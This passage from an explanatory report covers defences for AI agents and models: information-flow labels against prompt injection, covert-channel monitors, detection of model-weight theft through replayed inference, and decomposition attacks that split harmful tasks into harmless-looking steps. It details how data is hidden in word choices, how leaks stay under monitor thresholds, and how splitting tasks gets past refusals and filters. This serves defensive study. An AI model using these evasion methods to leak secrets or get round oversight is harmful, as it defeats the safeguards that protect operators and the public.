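A larger practical problem is that once the agent reads one untrusted email, everything afterwards is treated as untrusted, and the agent can then do very little. FIDES deals with this by keeping untrusted data out of the main model's context. The model gets a placeholder instead, such as the name of a stored email, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the email has to be read, FIDES gives it to a second model that has no tools. That model can write a summary, which is also stored behind a placeholder,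 or answer a narrow question, such as whether the email contains a meeting request.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with prompt injections. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With checks, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES, after the researchers reviewed the results by hand and discarded cases they thought the benchmark had scored wrongly. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers labelled as untrusted exactly the kinds of data that contain the benchmark's attacks, and a real company doesn't have a list of these.

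The cost was in completed tasks. These are the percentages without any attack, using GPT-4o, which is now an old model:

| | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Office** | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| **Travel** | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| **Banking** | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| **Slack (chat)** | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Some of the failures came from GPT-4o's trouble with placeholders. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, the travel figure for FIDES rose from 41% to 68%. Other failures would remain even with a perfect model, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a prompt injection works. The rules can't allow the task and forbid the attack unless somebody has marked the file as trusted.

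### Why one run can't show a leak

Labels restrict where data goes, but an agent can still reveal a secret through its decisions. Suppose Ana's assistant writes "Let's meet on Tuesday" to a supplier if the takeover is going ahead and "Let's meet on Wednesday" if it isn't. Neither message mentions the takeover, but a supplier who knows the rule learns the board's decision.

The standard guarantee against this is called noninterference: secret inputs must not change what an outsider sees. More exactly, take any two starting situations that are the same except for their secrets. If *O*(*x*) is everything an outsider can observe when the system starts from *x*, then

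*x*₁ and *x*₂ differ only in secrets ⟹ *O*(*x*₁) = *O*(*x*₂).

A language model's output is partly random, so the condition requires each possible observation to be equally likely in both situations. An assistant that proposes Tuesday half the time whatever the board decides meets the condition, but one that proposes Tuesday 90% of the time if the takeover is on and 10% if it's off does not.

Now suppose the takeover is on and the log shows that the assistant proposed Tuesday. Both assistants could have produced this log, and so could one that always proposes Tuesday. They differ in what they would have done if the takeover had been off, which didn't happen. More logs from the same week don't help, because the secret was the same in all of them. A runtime monitor that observes only the actual run therefore can't determine whether noninterference holds.

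One solution is to run the agent several times with different secrets and compare the outputs. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists such methods alongside those based on placeholders, and finds that both slow agents down substantially. The other solution is to enforce a stricter rule that a monitor can check in a single run, such as "send nothing to outsiders after reading a secret". The rule guarantees noninterference if it covers every route, but it also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the secret.

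Costa and colleagues considered that too restrictive. They proved a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which covers the data an agent passes along but not what an outsider can infer from its choice of actions. The Tuesday message could be a leak that explicit secrecy permits. Their model also leaves out timing and message length.

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) found a practical example of an agent leaking data through its actions. They gave an agent a shared page that mixed real and invented personal records and asked it to clean up the page. The entries it refused to delete revealed which ones were real. Their defence, FlowSeal, runs outside the agent's prompt and checks every write and share operation. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, it cut this leak from 34.7% under an earlier defence to zero. Across all their tests, between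 0% and 3.3% of the protected items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best other defence. They left prompt injection out of their threat model, so these results don't show that FlowSeal would stop an attack like EchoLeak.

### Where the tracking ends

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, object that a guarantee of this sort "holds only where the tracking reaches". Their example is CaMeL, another well-known system that protects agents with labels. CaMeL tracks data inside the program that the agent runs, but not in an ordinary retry loop around that program. Whether the checks block an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can leak one bit, and the loop allows many attempts. The secret would still get out through the loop even if the system's proof were flawless.

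They also criticise an exception that FIDES allows. When the second model can answer only yes or no, the operator may let the answer through even if it comes from untrusted or secret data, on the grounds that it carries at most one bit. This is a sensible way to let an agent check whether an email asks for a meeting, but someone looking at a single run can't tell whether a particular "yes" is harmless or part of a leak, and 256 such answers can carry an encryption key. Costa and colleagues left this option off in their tests, so the tests didn't measure its risk.

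Garby and colleagues' alternative is a small programming language, the LLMbda calculus, in which every value has a label and every operation passes it on. They proved a form of noninterference for all programs in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, and had a computer check the proof. The guarantee allows one kind of leak, in which a secret affects whether a run finishes, but it limits that leak. If a run fails to finish 2% of the time with one secret and 4% with another, the probability of any single observation can differ by at most 4 percentage points between the two.

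On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, and turning those checks on halves CaMeL's score. This suggests that a stronger guarantee doesn't have to make an agent less useful, although they tested only one of the four environments. The proof applies only to what happens inside the language. If an office program outside it loads images from answers, the company needs another safeguard there.

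### A few bits at a time

The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the underlying difficulty in 1973 as the confinement problem. A company gives a program confidential data and wants to be sure that the program can't pass it on. Even if the company blocks the obvious routes, the program can still signal through things that nobody intended for communication, which security researchers call covert channels.

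An agent has many covert channels through which it can leak data. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, distinguishes channels in the content of a message from those in its circumstances. Content channels include characters that readers can't see, spacing, the order of items, the choice between synonyms, and small changes to images or sound. Channels in the circumstances include the timing, length and number of messages. A list of permitted sites doesn't help if the person reading the signal can see messages to a permitted site, and a filter that searches for secrets won't detect the hidden data.

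Splitting a secret into a few ordinary pieces can make it harder for a filter to detect. When Lan and colleagues had their agent send the secret in four parts, the share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable secret data fell from 97% to 26%. The exact figures are doubtful because the paper gives a lower rate for the first three requests together than for the first one alone, which is impossible under its own definition. Splitting also made the attack less reliable, with at least some data arriving in 77% of runs, compared with 99% when the agent sent the secret whole.

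Metere, who works for a company in this business, built a monitor in May 2026 that tries to limit leaks without recognising the secret. It removes or rewrites many features that could carry hidden data. It also gives each destination an allowance of suspicious bits, similar to a token bucket in rate limiting. A scanner estimates the most hidden data that the suspicious parts of each message could hold and deducts that amount from the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages until the allowance refills.

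Suppose the allowance is 100 bits and refills at 50 bits a day. A 256-bit encryption key takes up 43 characters in a common encoding, and the scanner counts each character as 6 bits, for a total of 258. The agent can't send the key in one message, but it can send it in pieces. The initial 100 bits plus 50 a day reaches 258 after about 3.2 days, so the last piece leaves on the fourth day. A smaller allowance would slow the leak, but this one is already too small for a harmless tracking code of 20 random characters, which counts as 120 bits. Allowances for separate destinations also add up, so an attacker with three servers could collect the whole key on the first day.

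The allowance also counts only what the scanner finds suspicious. If the signal is in something that looks normal, such as the choice between Tuesday and Wednesday, there may be nothing to deduct. Metere concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by sending a message or not sending it. At one bit a message, the key needs 256 messages:

| Bits hidden in each message | Messages needed | At 50 messages a day | At one every 10 seconds |
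|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 5.1 days | 43 minutes |
| 8 | 32 | 15 hours | 5 minutes |

An agent that writes to customers could easily send 50 messages a day, and one that browses the web could make a request every ten seconds. The attacker may not need the whole key, because knowing 216 of the bits leaves about a trillion possibilities for the other 40, which a computer can try one after another.

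### Too small to cap, too fast to catch

A volume limit would have to be extremely strict to prevent this. To make the one-bit leak take a year, a company would have to limit its agent to about five messages a week. Ordinary limits on outgoing data are far looser. Even one megabyte a day is enough for 31,250 such keys. Volume limits make much more sense against theft of very large files, such as an AI model's weights.

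They can still be useful against someone who wants a whole customer database, or against a clumsy attacker who sends thousands of requests. Slowing a leak also gives other checks more time to detect it. But if a leak takes five days at one bit a message, the extra time helps only if somebody is looking for the pattern, and the agent might have sent each of those messages anyway.

An alarm raised after the data has left may be accurate but too late. Metere tested the monitor with working examples of covert channels, running 20 trials for each. In its default setting, the monitor completely removed invisible characters and several other hidden signals. For signals hidden in spacing, punctuation, synonyms and encoded blocks of text, it raised an alarm in every trial but let the whole signal through, because blocking these from the start would also interfere with legitimate messages. Setting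 every stage to block closed all of these channels. Metere wrote both the attacks and the defence, so an attacker with a different method might do better.

An alarm that goes off after the first 1% of a large data theft can save the other 99%, but a secret that fits into one web address is gone before the alarm goes off. How much the alarm helps then depends on whether the company can still make the secret useless. It can replace an encryption key or a password within minutes, perhaps before the thief has used it, but it can't replace a patient's diagnosis. If a rival learns the price in a takeover bid, the board can at most change the bid.

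## Model weights leaving a data centre inside ordinary answers

Limits on how much data can leave a data centre could do a lot to protect an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its owner's safeguards. A model often has hundreds of billions of weights, and a one-terabyte model takes up as much space as 31 billion encryption keys. Stealing one therefore means moving far more data than stealing a password, which such limits do little to protect.

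The company has to keep the weights on its inference servers, the machines that run the model and send answers to customers. Suppose an intruder has taken over one of these servers. Sending out the weights file directly would probably set off an alarm, so the intruder changes how the server picks its words. Where the model could equally well write "big" or "large", one choice stands for 0 and the other for 1. An accomplice with an ordinary customer account collects the answers and reads the bits of the file from the word choices. Hiding data in innocent-looking material like this is called steganography. The answers still read as decent advice about, say, tax returns, so nothing in them would trigger a content filter.

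A company that sells a model's answers has to let them leave its data centre, so it can't close off this route for stealing the model's weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) states that inference providers often have to let out hundreds of gigabytes a day.

### How long a theft takes

The time needed to steal a model this way is

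days = size of the model / (traffic per day × share of traffic that can carry hidden data).

Stealing a 1 TB model through traffic of 1,000 GB a day takes about one day if all of the traffic can carry stolen data. If only 0.5% can, the thief gets 5 GB a day and needs 200 days. The company can therefore slow the theft by reducing either the total traffic or the share that can carry stolen data.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea of strict upload limits for inference servers to a 2024 proposal by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt suggested allowing only as much outgoing data as customers need, and compressing the answers so that the limit could be lower. A 10 GB limit, for example, would prevent an intruder from stealing more than 10 GB over the network, regardless of how they got in or hid the data.

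*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) develops the compression idea. Text generally compresses much better than weights, so compression allows a tighter limit on outgoing data without cutting customers off. In the design it outlines, only a weaker model writes to customers. It consults the strongest model by asking questions whose answers are strictly limited in bits.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave its systems. It expected the limits eventually to be low enough that even a thief who had broken deep into those systems would find it very hard to take the weights before being noticed. In a longer report that month, Anthropic called the control experimental and said it may one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Its February 2026 risk report makes a more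 modest claim, that the limits make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the limits, so an outsider can't put them into the formula.

### Smaller files and richer answers

Brown and colleagues used a more detailed version of the formula. It multiplies the number of accounts the thief controls by the data each one receives, and it allows the thief to compress the weights first. They assumed a model of 1.8 trillion parameters (3.6 TB), 200,000 accounts, and hidden data in 10% of what those accounts receive. Their assumptions give these times:

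| What each account receives daily | Full weights | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

A company that sells only text is in a much stronger position than one that also sells speech. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the text model from the servers that produce images and sound, so that the machines holding its weights need to send only text.

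The right-hand column is probably too pessimistic for now. A thief can compress the weights more heavily than a company would for its own products, because further training after the theft can repair the damage. Brown and colleagues tried this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, reducing each parameter from 16 bits to 1.15. After repair, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 56.5% for the original. Random weights given the same repair training scored about 26%, close to guessing, so the compressed file had preserved the model's knowledge.

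At 0.58 bits, which is closer to 32-fold compression, the score fell to 48.4%. The score of a larger model, Qwen2-7B, fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits, though it received only a twentieth as much repair training. The paper also suggests that compression of 100-fold or more may be possible for large models. This estimate is based on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, without a full test of the model's performance. A company should still plan for roughly the 14-fold reduction in the first test, which would cut a 200-day theft to about two weeks.

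Making a theft take longer also helps only if somebody is reasonably likely to notice it. If the chance of detection is *p* each day, the thief escapes notice for *T* days with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. A 200-day theft succeeds 82% of the time if *p* is 0.1%, and 13% of the time if *p* is 1%. Brown and colleagues treat *p* as fixed, although a thief who moves data faster would presumably be easier to catch.

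### Why reading the answers isn't enough

A simple filter can look for long strings of digits or other signs of encoded data, but an intruder can avoid it by turning the numbers into words. A better filter flags improbable text, but the text stays probable if the intruder encodes the data by choosing only between likely words.

Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem that applies to future filters as well as current ones. Roughly, for any efficient check on text, there is a way to hide data that triggers the check hardly more often than honest text does. The theorem assumes that basic cryptography works, and the hiding method may be too slow to use. The amount of data that can be hidden is close to the amount of randomness in honest answers, so limiting the leak requires dealing with that randomness.

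### Replaying the answer

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server uses a pseudorandom number to pick one. The pseudorandom numbers are all computed from a starting value called the seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, a server that follows this procedure should pick the same tokens again.

In inference verification, the company logs each prompt, answer and seed, and a separate trusted machine checks a random selection. The machine runs the logged answer through its own copy of the model and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position, given the tokens before it. It can do this for all positions in one pass, which is several times more efficient than generating the answer again. This runtime monitor checks how the text was produced without evaluating its meaning.

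Replays don't match perfectly because computers round their results and graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. The verifier therefore estimates how likely the seed was to produce each token, allowing for these small errors, and flags tokens whose likelihood falls below a threshold.

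This limits what any intruder can hide, however clever the code. If the verifier would accept only one token at some position, the intruder has no choice there and can send nothing. If it would accept two, the choice between them carries one bit. In general, if it would accept *A*ₜ tokens at position *t*, then

hidden bits in the answer ≤ log₂ *A*₁ + log₂ *A*₂ + log₂ *A*₃ + …

An intruder who wants to send more has to use tokens that the verifier flags.

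Rinberg and colleagues measured this limit on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an intruder who avoided the flags could use less than 0.5% of the channel. The 200 days in the earlier example come from this result. One of the researchers works at Anthropic, as does one of those behind the newer test described below.

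The slowdown is smaller against a careful thief. The one-day figure assumes that all the traffic carries stolen data, which even a crude filter would notice. If the thief could otherwise hide data in 10% of the traffic, as Brown and colleagues assume, verification extends the theft from 10 days to 200, a factor of 20 rather than 200. However, 0.5% is an upper limit, and a real code would probably carry less, which would make the theft take longer.

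The false-alarm rate is also unclear. It is below 10⁻², or 1% of honest tokens, in the paper's abstract, but 10⁻²%, a hundred times lower, in its list of contributions. If errors were independent, the first rate would produce a false alarm in over 99% of 500-token answers and the second in about 5%. Even 5% would be too many for a company that sends millions of answers a day to investigate one by one.

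Commercial servers may also be noisier than the ones in the experiment. When the researchers sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers branched at about 5% of positions, compared with 0.2% for a Llama model on their own machine. Each extra branch is a place where an intruder could hide data, though this test used only a single prompt. Many companies also speed up inference by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to check. This can widen the choice of tokens further, and the main experiments didn't cover it.

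The guarantee holds only if the verifier is honest, the log is complete and protected from tampering, and the intruder can't choose the seeds or predict which answers the verifier will replay. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that no information leaves through side channels such as the timing of messages. The verifier is another target for theft because it also holds a copy of the model, but it only needs to send out verdicts, so it can have a far stricter limit on outgoing data.

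If these conditions hold, the company doesn't have to replay every answer. When 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100.

### Adding up weak evidence

One odd token proves little, so the company has to combine evidence from many answers. Doing this carelessly creates false alarms. If a test has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the company runs it on 250 independent batches of honest answers, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. Running one large test at the end avoids this problem but gives the thief more time.

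*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) solved this with an e-process, a statistical test that works like a gambler's account. The account starts at 1. Before each answer, the test bets part of the balance that the answer will contain a suspicious mismatch between the token sent and the token replayed. If the server is honest, the odds are fair or slightly unfavourable, so the balance isn't expected to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance of an honest server's balance *ever* reaching 200 is then at most 1 in 200, no matter how often anyone checks it.

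Suppose at most 10% of honest answers contain such a mismatch. One possible bet multiplies the balance by 2.8 when there is a mismatch and by 0.8 when there isn't. The bet is fair because 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. If an intruder raises the rate of mismatches to 50%, a typical pair of answers contains one mismatch and multiplies the balance by 2.8 × 0.8 = 2.24. After 14 such answers, the balance is about 283 and the alarm has gone off. In the actual test, the size of the bet depends on the answers seen so far.

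Between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence that weights are leaking. Most honest mismatches happen where two tokens were nearly tied, so Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues look for mismatches where one token was a clear winner. They use seven definitions of "clear", run an account for each and average the balances. They estimate the rate of these mismatches in honest answers from a trusted period and allow another 0.5% for the risk that the estimates are too low, which brings the lifetime chance of a false alarm to at most 1%.

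The researchers tested four open models, drawing 1,000 random sequences of 250 answers for each. An intruder who couldn't see the seed was caught every time, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and no honest sequence raised an alarm. They also tried the earlier rule from Rinberg and colleagues, raising an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. That version missed this attack completely and raised an alarm on every honest sequence. The comparison is a bit harsh, because Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left open how to combine tokens into an alarm.

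An intruder who knows the seed can hide data only where two tokens are nearly tied, which makes the mismatches look honest. Each cell below gives the hidden bits per token and the share of sequences caught within 250 answers:

| | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | 0.007: 0% | 0.018: 46% | 0.036: 100% |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 0.010: 6% | 0.026: 100% | 0.047: 100% |
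| **OLMoE-1B-7B** | 0.010: 0% | 0.024: 0% | 0.046: 2% |
| **Qwen3-30B-A3B** | 0.007: 0% | 0.017: 0% | 0.030: 0% |

The last two models produce more honest mismatches, including some with a clear winner, so the leak can't be distinguished from them. A company can't assume that a monitor that works for one model will work for another.

Keeping the seed away from the inference server would help, but an intruder with full control of an ordinary server can probably read the seed. The accomplice in these tests also needed to see the probabilities of alternative tokens. Anthropic's interface doesn't return those probabilities. This blocks the codes used in the experiment, but not slower codes that require only the text.

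The 1% guarantee also holds only if customers' questions and the serving software stay the same as in the trusted period, so a new product or a software update may mean measuring the honest rates again. If the intruder was already leaking weights during the trusted period, the test treats the leak as normal. The experiment processed one request at a time, whereas commercial servers process many together, which tends to increase the noise.

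### Seventeen answers or half a trillion

Undetected leaks can expose an encryption key far sooner than a model's weights. At 0.03 bits a token, leaking a 256-bit key takes about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Leaking a 1 TB model takes about 270 trillion tokens, or more than 500 billion answers of that length. At roughly four bytes a token, a data centre sending 1,000 GB of text a day would take almost three years to produce that many, even with hidden data in every answer.

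In the fastest leak from Qwen3-30B-A3B, 250 answers totalling about 70,000 tokens could have carried about 2,100 hidden bits, enough for eight keys, without setting off an alarm. Even the intruder without the seed could send a few hundred bits before being caught. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say their method doesn't protect small secrets.

### When a cap protects a model

A cap on outgoing data protects a secret if stealing it requires sending out a lot of data, if the secret loses value during the time that takes, and if the cap covers every route by which data can leave. Model weights meet these conditions better than most secrets, but not completely.

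A daily cap on outgoing data protects the largest models most, because their weights take longest to steal. A model with 100 billion parameters at one byte each is 100 GB, so a thief who gets 5 GB a day would need 20 days to take it. Compressing the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter would reduce that to about three days. If a company also sells a smaller model, the same cap would protect it much less.

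Backups can further reduce the amount of data a thief needs to extract through answers. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who copies a terabyte-sized encrypted backup of the weights from a poorly guarded storage service. The thief then needs only the key from the main data centre, and a key fits into 17 answers. Neither a cap nor verification can stop a leak that small, so the company has to guard its backups and keys as carefully as its inference servers.

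Whether a 200-day delay is long enough depends on what the thief wants. Anthropic followed Claude Opus 4 with three newer Opus models in about nine months, so a competitor who spent 200 days stealing one would probably end up with an outdated product. The delay matters less to someone who wants a model without safeguards to help with a weapon, because a model that was dangerous when the theft began is still dangerous 200 days later, unless defences elsewhere have improved.

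The cap also has to apply to the data centre's total traffic. Rinberg and colleagues consider an intruder who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the model from each. For a 1 TB model, that is 100 MB per server. If each server had its own allowance of 5 GB a day, the whole model would be out in about half an hour, before anyone could respond. If the servers shared an allowance of 5 GB a day, the theft would take 200 days. The shared cap has to be enforced on equipment that the intruder doesn't control, since compromised servers could report false totals.

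Other routes may avoid the meter. An intruder can send data through the delay before each message. Rinberg and colleagues recommend sending answers at a steady pace and padding them to standard lengths, but customers would then wait longer for some answers. A developer's computer may also have permission to copy files to outside storage. Distillation needs no break-in, and neither the cap nor the verifier would flag the answers as abnormal.

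A network cap can't stop someone from carrying out a disk. Brown and colleagues and Rinberg and colleagues both exclude physical theft from their analyses. Such theft is plausible, since Wilkins (2026) reports in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* that thieves have taken an estimated $100 million worth of components from AI data centres since June 2026. Those thefts aren't evidence that anyone has stolen a model this way. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to its weights, which makes theft by an insider harder. But the company said in its February report that its protections don't yet cover insiders with access to systems that process the weights, or states with the most advanced methods of attack.

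If the weights get out, a hidden mark may at least show where they came from. Brown and colleagues embedded a 128-bit record of time and place in one layer of a model in a tenth of a second, and could still read it without errors after further training. A company could give each data centre its own mark and trace a stolen copy whether it left in answers or on a disk. Brown and colleagues didn't test whether a thief who knew about the mark could remove it.

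## A forbidden answer assembled from permitted ones

A village fair keeps the name of its baking judge secret, and the fair's chatbot refuses to reveal it. Dana, a contestant, instead asks which local bakers are competing this year, who is running a stall during the judging, and who judged in earlier years. The chatbot answers because visitors often ask such things. But the judge can't compete, run a stall while judging, or serve twice, so Dana rules out nearly everyone and is fairly sure that the judge is Ruth.

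Security researchers call this a decomposition attack. Each answer is true and harmless on its own, so a content filter that assessed every answer perfectly, one at a time, would still let Dana find the judge. The attack involves no hidden data and no break-in, unlike the thefts of passwords and model weights.

People have used the same method for fraud. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes applicants who wanted remote jobs under false identities and had language models draft cover letters and answer interview questions, as many honest applicants do.

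### How much the asker learns

In 2024 a group at the University of Toronto argued that filters check the wrong thing. A filter checks whether the model may give a particular answer, but the harm depends on what the asker can infer from all the answers together. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure this as

leakage = *p* · ln(*p* / *p*₀),

where *p*₀ is the asker's confidence in the right answer before the conversation and *p* is their confidence afterwards. If Dana's confidence in Ruth rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 3, or about 0.99 nats. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.)

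Suppose Dana's three answers are equally informative. Each alone would raise the confidence from 30% to only 54%, a leakage of 0.32, so a filter that allowed up to 0.5 per answer would pass all three.

The formula multiplies by *p* because a ratio alone can mislead. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is ninefold, and so is a rise from 10% to 90%, but only the second leaves the asker with an answer worth acting on. With the extra factor, the first scores 0.02 and the second 1.98. The formula also gives a low score when the asker could have found the answer in a library, because *p*₀ is then already high. However, *p*₀ differs from person to person, and the chatbot's owner doesn't know it.

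To test the attack, Glukhov and colleagues had a small model question a larger one about hazardous biology and chemistry. A filter, Llama-Guard-3, checked the prompts and answers. The researchers chose multiple-choice questions that this filter flagged, and the small model broke each into simpler ones, with about six exchanges per attack. They compared this with PAIR, a jailbreak that keeps rewording the forbidden question:

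| Small model and subject | Leakage, split questions | Leakage, jailbreak | Flags per attack, split questions | Flags per attack, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral-7B, biology** | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| **Mistral-7B, chemistry** | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| **Llama-8B, biology** | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| **Llama-8B, chemistry** | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

Splitting the question leaked more and set off fewer alarms in every row, although the difference in leakage for Mistral in chemistry could easily be due to chance. These are old models, but the tests below show the same problem in newer ones.

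### Refusing at random

Glukhov and colleagues also describe what a real guarantee would require. Their condition, which they call information censorship, is that the expected leakage must stay below a limit ε, regardless of the asker's questions or prior beliefs.

One way to meet the limit is to refuse at random. The owner works out *L*, the most that any single answer could leak, and the chatbot answers with probability

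*t* = ε / *L*,

or always, if *L* is below ε. Otherwise it returns an empty reply. With *L* = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it answers about one question in ten.

If Dana asks ten times, the chance of getting at least one answer is about 65%. The guarantee allows this because the limits for each question add up, so ten questions may leak up to ten times ε, or 1 nat. To keep the total for ten questions to 0.1 nats, the chatbot would have to answer only about one question in a hundred. This sum holds only if the answers don't depend on one another in certain ways. Otherwise, the theorem adds a further term and the total can be higher.

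If the chatbot answers only one question in ten, it is also a tenth as useful to an honest visitor who wants to know which stalls are open. A cleverer method might do better, but Glukhov and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every method that satisfies information censorship. Roughly, an honest user can learn a lot only if what they want to know is different enough from the forbidden answer, or if the reply makes an attacker more confident of something harmless. Questions about parking would be fine, but a vaccine researcher whose work overlaps with a forbidden subject would lose much more, because the same facts help both the researcher and an attacker.

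The researchers offer random refusal as an illustration. It would be very hard to use in practice, because to calculate *L* the owner would need a list of every forbidden question and a good idea of what all possible attackers already know.

### What a database can do that a chatbot can't

Database designers encountered this problem decades ago. Suppose a payroll system reveals total salaries for groups but never one person's pay. A manager makes two routine requests, one for the design team's total and one for the total of team members who joined before March. If only Priya has joined since then, the difference between the two totals is her salary.

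Removing names from the data doesn't solve this, since people can often identify someone from a combination of details. In 2006 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proposed differential privacy, which adds random noise to each result so that no single person's record affects it much. More exactly, take two databases that differ in one person's record. For any set of possible results *S*,

P(result from the first is in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε · P(result from the second is in *S*).

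With ε = 0.1, one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. The privacy losses add up over queries, so the database's owner can set a budget. If the budget is 1 and each query uses 0.1, the database answers ten queries and then stops, whatever the purpose of the queries.

Glukhov and colleagues took differential privacy as their model, and random refusal comes from a similar technique for protecting people who answer surveys. But chatbots lack much of what makes differential privacy practical for databases.

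The noise added by differential privacy does little harm to a large statistic. At ε = 0.1, a count is typically off by about ten, which hardly matters in a city of 100,000. But a computer program with a few random changes probably won't run, so a chatbot mostly has to choose between answering and refusing. A database's owner also knows exactly what to protect (each person's record), and the privacy guarantee holds whatever an attacker already knows, whereas a chatbot's owner would have to list the dangerous conclusions in advance and guess what an attacker knows.

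A database can count everyone's queries against one budget, but a chatbot's hundreds of millions of users would exhaust a shared budget almost immediately. The operator would have to give each person a separate budget, which requires knowing which accounts belong to the same person.

A simpler budget would just limit the number of questions. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a formula for how many questions an attacker needs:

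*N* ≥ log₂(1 / error) / (bits leaked per answer).

If each answer leaks 0.01 bits, an attacker who accepts a 1% chance of error needs at least 665 queries. In experiments on attacks such as extracting a model's hidden instructions, the attacker needed about a thousand queries when it saw only the answers, about a hundred when it also saw the token probabilities, and a few dozen when it saw the model's full reasoning. Doubling the leakage roughly halved the number of queries.

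The formula can't be right in every case, because an answer that settles a yes-or-no question carries one bit and leaves no error, yet the formula would require seven such answers for a 1% error. It makes more sense for secrets with many possible values, such as a long hidden text. A decomposition attack needs only a handful of answers, each carrying far more than 0.01 bits. A limit of five questions would hardly inconvenience an attacker with two accounts, but it would make the chatbot nearly useless for everyone else.

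### Harmful jobs in six steps

Attackers can split up tasks for agents as well as questions for chatbots. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks in a simulated company, such as falsifying audit records or changing salaries. They designed each task as a chain of steps in which no single step does the harm. GPT-4o then divided each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average.

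The researchers gave each task to seven agents, first as a whole and then one subtask at a time. In the second case, they cleared the conversation after every subtask to imitate an attacker using several accounts, but kept any changes to files and databases.

| | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| **Six agents: refused** | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| **Six agents: fully completed** | at most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
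| **Qwen3-Coder-30B: refused** | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| **Qwen3-Coder-30B: fully completed** | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The six agents included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A split task counted as refused if the agent refused any of its subtasks, so the low refusal rates are not due to a strict definition of refusal.

Separate filters did no better. Three guard models that saw the subtasks without context rated about 97% of them harmless. If flags were independent across subtasks, about one task in six would contain a flagged step, and the attacker could presumably reword that step and try again.

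When a split attack failed, it was usually because the agent made a mistake. Refusals accounted for at most 32% of the failures. Access to a strong model also helps an attacker a lot, since a weak model with its safety training removed refused nothing but completed no whole tasks.

Brown and colleagues found a similar pattern in their covert-misuse study, which used 50 hard biology questions. GPT-5 gave the right answer to 1.3% of them when asked directly. When a weaker model split up the questions and combined GPT-5's replies, the pair got 50.6% right. The questions were multiple choice, so some of those answers were lucky guesses. Splitting made much less difference with o3-mini, which already answered 77.7% when asked directly, so the method is most useful against the models that refuse most often.

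### Monitors that remember

These tests mostly measured models that see one piece at a time. A monitor that keeps the history has a better chance of detecting misuse. Brown and colleagues propose storing each user's recent questions and answers and blocking the user once, taken together, they provide enough evidence of misuse.

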